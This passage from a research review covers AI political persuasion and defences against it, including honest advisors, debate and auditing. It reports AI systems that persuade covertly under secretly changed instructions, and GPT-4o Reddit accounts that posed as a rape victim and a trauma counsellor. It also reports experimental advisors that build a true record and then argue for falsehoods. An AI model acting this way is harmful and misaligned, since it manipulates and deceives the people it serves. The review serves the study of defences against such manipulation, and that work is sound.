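Chandler concludes that TruthBot worked best where there was a clear scientific consensus and less well on contested political questions, but the results only partly fit this pattern. In one combination of models, TruthBot reversed the effect of manipulation on vaccines, fluoride and the economics of quantitative easing, but hardly reduced it on 5G masts or economic sanctions. Yet scientists largely agree about 5G, while quantitative easing is a disputed economic policy. On sanctions, even balanced answers moved the simulated users away from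 the position that Chandler had marked as correct, which may have been the wrong one. Anyone who builds a political advisor will face similar disputes about what the evidence supports.

Comparing the two answers can also help detect manipulation. When another model did this, it correctly classified the first answer as manipulative or honest 83% to 96% of the time for five of the six combinations. For the sixth, it was right only 61% of the time because it labeled far too many honest answers manipulative. Comparing answers is better suited to detecting paltering than searching for suspicious wording, because a fuller answer reveals what the persuader left out.

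### Correcting a political belief years later

Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues on Democracy*, tested correction on a highly partisan subject. Before the 2024 American election, they recruited 1,802 Republicans who believed claims of fraud in the 2020 election. An AI discussed each person's own claim with them and used facts to argue against it. The correction came long after the original persuasion, and nobody was present to defend the claim. The conversations reduced people's confidence in their claims, and those with the strongest beliefs at the start changed the most.

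The changes were small. *Supplementary Materials for Dialogues on Democracy* reports how likely participants thought it was, on a 100-point scale, that fraud had changed the election result. In one experiment, the factual conversation lowered this rating by 2.5 points more than an AI that simply told people they were wrong. In the other, the difference was 2.8 points compared with a chat about cats and dogs.

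It is also unclear how much of this came from the facts. In the experiment with the chat about pets, a third group talked with an AI told to reject the fraud claims without facts or reasoning. Their rating fell by 3.3 points, about as much as with the factual conversation. The facts made a clearer difference to the specific claim each person had described, such as a story about miscounted ballots. Confidence in these claims fell by 3.1 points after the factual conversation but did not fall after the bare denial. Some participants may have lowered their general rating merely because the AI disagreed with them, but needed evidence to change their minds about a specific claim.

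These effects are much smaller than those in the conspiracy experiments, where a correction immediately after a misleading conversation more than reversed the conversation's effect. People who have believed a claim for years, and whose party has repeated it, may be harder to persuade than people who were unsure until an AI convinced them a few minutes earlier. The experiments also differed in other ways, but the contrast is a reason to have an advisor respond as soon as a misleading message arrives.

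| Test | What the defender did | When it acted | Was the topic political? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poonsiriwong and colleagues | Warned, without arguing | Before the conversation or during it, depending on the version | No: travel and a work presentation |
| Smith and colleagues | Warned and explained the tactic and aim | During the conversation, from the persuader's third reply | No: everyday advice |
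| Chandler | Gave a balanced answer of its own | Alongside each of the persuader's answers | Partly: 6 of 15 propositions, with simulated users |
| Hopkins and colleagues | Argued against a false belief | Years after the belief had spread | Yes: fraud in the 2020 election |

None of these tests let the persuader answer the defender. A campaign that expected voters to have advisors could adapt its chatbot, for instance by training it on the advisors' replies. Chandler acknowledges that a persuader aware of TruthBot might write answers that look balanced but still mislead. A stronger model would probably be better at this, so a gap in ability could matter more once campaigns designed their messages around the advisor.

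## Would citizens consult the honest advisor, and could they tell that it is honest?

Even a quick and capable advisor protects a voter only if she reads what it writes and believes it. Researchers paid people in the debate experiments to read both sides of an argument, but a voter can ignore one side or both. A single vote rarely decides an election, so she has little reason to spend an evening checking a campaign's claims about rents. Persuaders also need her attention, so evidence on how often people listen to political AI is relevant both to the threat of manipulation and to the protection an advisor could offer.

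### How often does a chatbot get to talk about politics?

For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Yamil Velez, Julian Nikolovski and Joshua Kalla built an AI assistant much like ChatGPT and invited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. After four weeks, they divided 3,160 users into three groups. For one group, the researchers secretly instructed the assistant to argue against the user's own view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever it could do so naturally. The other two groups used the ordinary assistant, and eight weeks later one of them also had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

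The eight weeks of covert persuasion changed support for a monthly payment of $1,500 by about 1 percentage point in the intended direction, compared with 21 points for the one open conversation. The 1-point change could easily be chance (95% confidence interval −1.6 to 3.7), although an effect was just detectable on a more sensitive three-question scale. The comparison somewhat favours the open conversation, because the researchers measured its effect immediately. Covert persuasion had about three times its average effect on people whose conversations had offered an opening for persuasion in the 24 hours before the final survey, but that was still less than a third of the open conversation's effect.

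The assistant seldom had a chance to persuade anyone. The researchers paid participants to have at least ten conversations a week, and they picked a subject that comes up naturally in talk about jobs, money and AI. After five weeks, it had come up for only a third of the covert group. The researchers then added an economics story to everyone's daily news digest and suggested economic topics on the home page, but the subject still never came up for 40% of the group. The assistant raised it in only about 3.4% of conversations. When it did, it typically wrote 54 words about it, compared with 212 in the open conversation.

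The researchers used people's earlier conversations to predict how many openings each of them would give the assistant to persuade them. The third of users with the most predicted openings had 2.4 times as many persuasive conversations as the third with the fewest, but they were no more persuaded. Passing remarks may persuade much less than a sustained argument. When the researchers paid participants to discuss social media in an earlier week, a version of the assistant with similar instructions to praise it moved attitudes about five times as far as the covert campaign did.

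These results suggest that a company that secretly changed its assistant's instructions would win over few people on a single issue. If the assistant argued more often or more forcefully, users would be more likely to notice. Participants rated even this restrained version slightly more biased than the ordinary assistant, and were slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it. A determined company could do more than the researchers did, for instance by training a model specially to persuade. But it would not be paying people to chat, and people hold firmer opinions on many political issues than on basic income.

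An advisor that waits for questions would have the same difficulty. According to Anthropic figures cited by Velez and colleagues, about 51 in every 10,000 American conversations with Claude in the last week of September 2026, just over five weeks before the midterm elections to Congress, were about elections or voting. About one in 10,000 asked for a voting recommendation. People who raise politics with a chatbot are probably the most politically engaged, and their opinions tend to be the hardest to change. Others may decline an invitation to talk. Huxiu's *AI的说服靠的不是懂你，是把你淹没* (2026), a Chinese article about a news feature in *Science*, reports second-hand that only 73 of 8,000 people were willing to discuss politics with an AI.

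A voter's advisor would therefore have to speak up without being asked, as the barking dog in the AI Watchdog experiment did. Unlike a covert persuader, it has the campaign's message as a cue, and it can write more than a passing remark because it doesn't need to disguise its purpose. But frequent interruptions may annoy the voter, and if she likes the candidate, she may mistake an honest correction for bias. Some corrections might reach people indirectly, through other people's posts, since participants in the conspiracy experiments were more willing to post against a theory than for it.

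### Did AI persuasion show up in the 2026 midterms?

Unlike a covert assistant, a campaign's chatbot can start the conversation. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* describes a growing number of campaigns that used AI to text voters before the midterms. Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for Congress in West Virginia, used AI this way even though he calls himself "personally pretty against AI." Such systems can hold thousands of conversations a day. Campaigns use them to record what voters care about and sometimes to try to change their minds.

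In one campaign cited in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026), only 1.7% of the targeted voters responded to the chatbot, and 10% to 20% of those stayed engaged for an hour or more. At that rate, a campaign that texted 100,000 people would get 1,700 replies and between 170 and 340 long conversations. Even if the chatbot shifted support among all 1,700 by 21 percentage points, as the open conversation about basic income did, the campaign would gain about 360 votes, which could decide a very close race but not most others.

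Tadepalli argues that experiments test "easy-mode persuasion," because participants agree in advance to give the AI their attention. *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) similarly argues that persuasiveness is the easy part. Simon, an Oxford researcher who studies AI's effects on society, considers it difficult to get someone's attention and harder still to change an opinion they already hold.

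Tadepalli also looks for signs of AI persuasion in the election results. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements, and Republicans accounted for about 90% of it. If the advertisements had changed many minds, Tadepalli would expect Republicans to have beaten their polls. Instead, the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races. Foreign influence operations also show little sign of success. OpenAI's first report on those that used ChatGPT covered five operations, and none scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far they spread.

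But the election results are weak evidence. Polls can miss for many reasons, and the Republicans might have lost by more without the advertisements. Seeing an advertisement made with AI is also quite different from talking with an AI. The reply rate is more directly relevant, but it comes from a single campaign, and interpreting it would require knowing the rate for texts from human volunteers.

A campaign could benefit from chatbots even if most voters ignore them, because their low cost could partly make up for the lack of attention. Simon cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that persuading one voter with a language model costs $48 to $75, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 by traditional methods.

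In *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, an article for the research organisation Forethought, Linch (2026) agrees that AI is probably less persuasive in the world than in experiments, but gives an exception. Researchers from Zurich secretly ran GPT-4o accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum, where the accounts ranked at about the 98th percentile of users at changing people's minds. Contractors who rated GPT-4o's written arguments in an OpenAI test had put it at only about the 78th percentile. The Reddit accounts also posed as people such as a rape victim and a trauma counsellor. Ethical rules normally prevent experimenters from using such tactics, so most experiments may understate what an unscrupulous persuader could do. But people use that forum to invite challenges to their views, so the accounts did not have to overcome the lack of attention that Simon and Tadepalli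 describe.

Another objection is that the difficulty may not last. In *Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion* (2026), Linch argues that AI could soon influence people more effectively than the best human persuaders. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* adds that an AI could target a person's allies and nearly all the information she sees, and that she might be unable to avoid it. If most of her news and messages came through AI, a persuader would no longer need her to answer a text. This forecast doesn't contradict what Simon and Tadepalli observed in 2026, but it suggests that voters should have working advisors before they rely on AI for most of what they read.

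### How people learned whom to trust

A voter who does read her advisor's messages still needs a way to tell whether it is honest. Jones and colleagues studied this in four experiments with questions about physics, probability, logic and general knowledge. One question was whether a billiard ball would be smoother than the Earth shrunk to the same size.

Participants first answered 30 such questions, choosing between two answers and stating their confidence. They then discussed five of the questions, for up to five minutes each, with an advisor that argued for an assigned answer. In the first four conversations, the advisor was always right, right half the time or always wrong, depending on the participant's group. In the fifth, it disagreed with every participant. The researchers measured how often people then adopted its answer, and whether this depended on its record in the first four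 conversations.

| Experiment | Who received advice | Did they learn the correct answers? | How often the advisor won the fifth conversation, by its earlier record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 123 students | Yes | Always right 95%, half right 80%, always wrong 61% |
| 2 | 128 students | No | Always right 90%, half right 88%, always wrong 89% |
| 3 | 203 students | About half did | With answers: always right 67%, always wrong 21%. Without: always right 38%, always wrong 48% |
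| 4 | 263 adults recruited online | Yes | AI: always right 90%, half right 55%. Humans: always right 51%, half right 45% |

People learned from the AI's record only when the researchers told them the correct answer after each conversation. Without this feedback, an advisor that had been wrong four times in a row was as persuasive as one that had been right four times.

In the third experiment, "always wrong" and "always right" describe only the first four conversations. In the fifth, both advisors argued for a wrong answer to the question that the participant had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average). The experiment shows that, without feedback, either advisor could often talk people out of a correct answer they had been almost certain of. It doesn't show that a bad record made an advisor more persuasive, because the difference between 48% and 38% could easily be chance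 (p = 0.35).

People's trust in the AI started high and fell only when they saw evidence of errors. In the first conversation of the fourth experiment, the AI persuaded 83% of those who disagreed with it, while human advisors persuaded 50%. Voters may therefore trust a new AI advisor before it has earned their trust, and they may also trust a persuader posing as an advisor.

Even with feedback, people in the first experiment followed the always-wrong advisor 61% of the time on a question they were unsure about. They knew it was often wrong and rated its reliability at 2.5 out of 7. But they could not tell why, and thought the advisor was about as likely to have made mistakes as to have been instructed to mislead them. This difference matters to a voter, who might keep using an advisor that makes occasional mistakes about housing but should drop one that works for a campaign.

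Liking an advisor is also a poor guide to its honesty. Advisors that flattered people in their opening message were more likely to win them over, but the researchers did not vary flattery separately, so it may not have been the cause. In the conspiracy experiments in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), people gave better ratings to the AI that misled them.

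### When people resisted false advice

Jones and colleagues also estimated that, across all four experiments, an AI arguing for the truth was about 1 percentage point more likely to succeed than one arguing for a falsehood when the person was 50% confident in her own answer, and about 17 points more likely when she was 90% confident.

Nearly all of this advantage came from people who were right to begin with. As their confidence rose from 50% to 90%, the AI's estimated chance of talking them out of the correct answer fell from 82% to 60%. Among people who began with the wrong answer, the same rise in confidence lowered the AI's chance of correcting them only from 83% to 77%. Honest advisors could apparently correct even confident errors. But this may not hold in politics, because people are often more attached to their political views than to their answers about billiard balls.

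People's confidence also didn't reliably show who needed help. When they were at least 90% confident in an answer, they were wrong 45% of the time. Participants who enjoy effortful thinking were somewhat harder to persuade than others, but those who considered themselves experts in a subject were not.

Participants who rejected a false claim did not become more suspicious of the advisor that made it. In the third experiment, participants who received no feedback sided with the AI in 81% of early disagreements when it was right and 48% when it was wrong. But those who had rejected several false claims were just as likely to believe the next one. They may have been confident enough to keep their own answers but not to conclude that the advisor was unreliable.

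In these early disagreements, truth had an advantage in conversation but not when the "advisor" was a one-line hint that gave the answer without reasons. This suggests that people need an exchange of reasons to catch a falsehood. However, they may not question an AI very hard. In *From People to Prompts*, Tomaino (2026) describes studies in which participants discussed matters of opinion, such as whether morning or evening is better for exercise. An AI wrote all the replies, but some participants believed they came from a person. Those who knew they were talking to an AI argued back less and were more easily persuaded. Many people think an AI's position is fixed, so they see little point in disputing it. A voter with that attitude might accept both the chatbot's claim and her advisor's correction without testing either.

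### Why politics rarely reveals who was right

In the experiments, participants got immediate feedback from a source they had no reason to doubt. Jones and colleagues point out that feedback in real life may come late, have several possible explanations, or never come, as with many political disputes.

The referendum on the housing plan has all three problems. Suppose the voter's advisor tells her that extending the plan will slow the rise in rents. The extension passes, and rents rise 4% a year for the next five years. Without it they might have risen 6%, or only 2%. Interest rates and a large new employer could also have affected rents, and nobody can observe the same city without the extension. If voters reject the extension, nobody will find out what it would have done. Either way, each party will explain the figures differently, and the voter will also have to decide whose explanation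 to trust.

Some political claims are easier to settle, such as whether a bill passed or a candidate made a remark. An advisor could publish its record on such claims. This would help to expose a careless advisor, but a clever deceiver might tell the truth whenever someone could check. In the third experiment, an advisor built a perfect record and then argued for a false answer. It succeeded 67% of the time with people who had seen proof of its record, and 38% of the time with people who had not. Such feedback did protect people from an advisor that was consistently wrong.

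Outside auditors could do some of the checking that voters cannot. Velez and colleagues note that covert persuasion has to appear in what a chatbot writes, so auditors could ask it the same questions repeatedly and look for a growing political slant. Auditors could also ask matching questions about both parties and compare the answers. A general shift to the left or right would be easier to find than a lie told to a few thousand voters in one district. Voters would have to trust the auditors, but they could rely on tests of thousands of answers instead of their own impressions of a few.

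### One trusted advisor or two opposed ones

Debate needs less trust because it does not assume that either side is honest. Each debater tries to win, and the judge relies on each to expose the other's errors. Nobody checks a single defensive advisor on the voter's behalf. The campaign's chatbot may dispute the advisor's corrections, but it does so in the campaign's interest.

Even so, a single honest advisor can be more useful than a debate. In the COVID-19 experiment, people were right 84% of the time after a lone advisor argued for the truth, 37% after it argued for a falsehood, and 70% after a debate. If p is the chance that the advisor is honest, then

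expected accuracy with a lone advisor = 84% × p + 37% × (1 − p)

This equals 70% when p is about 0.7. On these figures, a citizen should listen to her advisor alone if she is 90% sure it is honest, but hear a debate if she is only half sure. The threshold is rough, and probably too high, because the debate judges had more practice. The harder problem is that a citizen without feedback has little basis for estimating p.

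A voter with two opposed advisors would not have to estimate how honest either one is. She might use one from each party, or two that argue for assigned sides. But she would have to read both and compare their evidence, and the advisors would have to be about equally able and have a real incentive to expose each other. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* cautions that even if two AIs do not collude, using both helps only as much as debate itself works. And a voter who ignores one political message is unlikely to read a debate about it. She may read only the advisor that agrees with her, which would leave her relying on a single advisor that she chose for its agreement rather than its honesty.

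A compromise is a single advisor that also shows the best opposing case on important questions. Suppose the advisor tells the voter that the campaign's rent figure is misleading. Below the reply is a short objection from a separate model, which is that rents in the neighbouring cities rose faster partly because those cities had been unusually cheap. She can then ask her advisor to respond, or decide that the advisor's comparison is weaker than it looked. This takes less reading than a full debate and gives her some protection if her advisor is biased.

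The advisor must not control the opposing model's objection, because a dishonest advisor would request a weak one to appear fair. The opposing model should therefore come from another company or from the campaign itself, and the voter should see its words unedited. Ideally, the voter could also consult it herself, since a dishonest advisor might never decide that a question matters enough to bring in the opposing model.

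| Arrangement | What the citizen has to do | What the AI systems have to be like | Which results support it |
|---|---|---|---|
| One trusted advisor | Choose an honest advisor and keep listening to it | Honest, and able to find what the persuader left out | Lone advisors corrected many errors when they argued for the truth, but Jones and colleagues found that people could not identify a bad one without feedback |
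| Two opposed advisors | Read both sides and weigh their evidence | Opposed and about equally able, though neither has to be honest | Khan and colleagues, Carro and colleagues, and Rahman and colleagues found that debate made people more accurate, but they paid people to read both sides |
| One advisor that calls up the opposing case | Read a short objection on important questions | The objection comes from a capable system that the advisor does not control | Indirect: a critic's first statement did nearly all the work in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, and Chandler's second answer reduced manipulation of simulated users |

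The compromise seems the most practical of the three for everyday use, because it requires extra attention only on important questions and does not depend entirely on trust. But the evidence for it comes from AI judges and simulated users. Researchers could test it with real voters by secretly making some advisors dishonest, offering every voter the opposing case, and recording how many open it.
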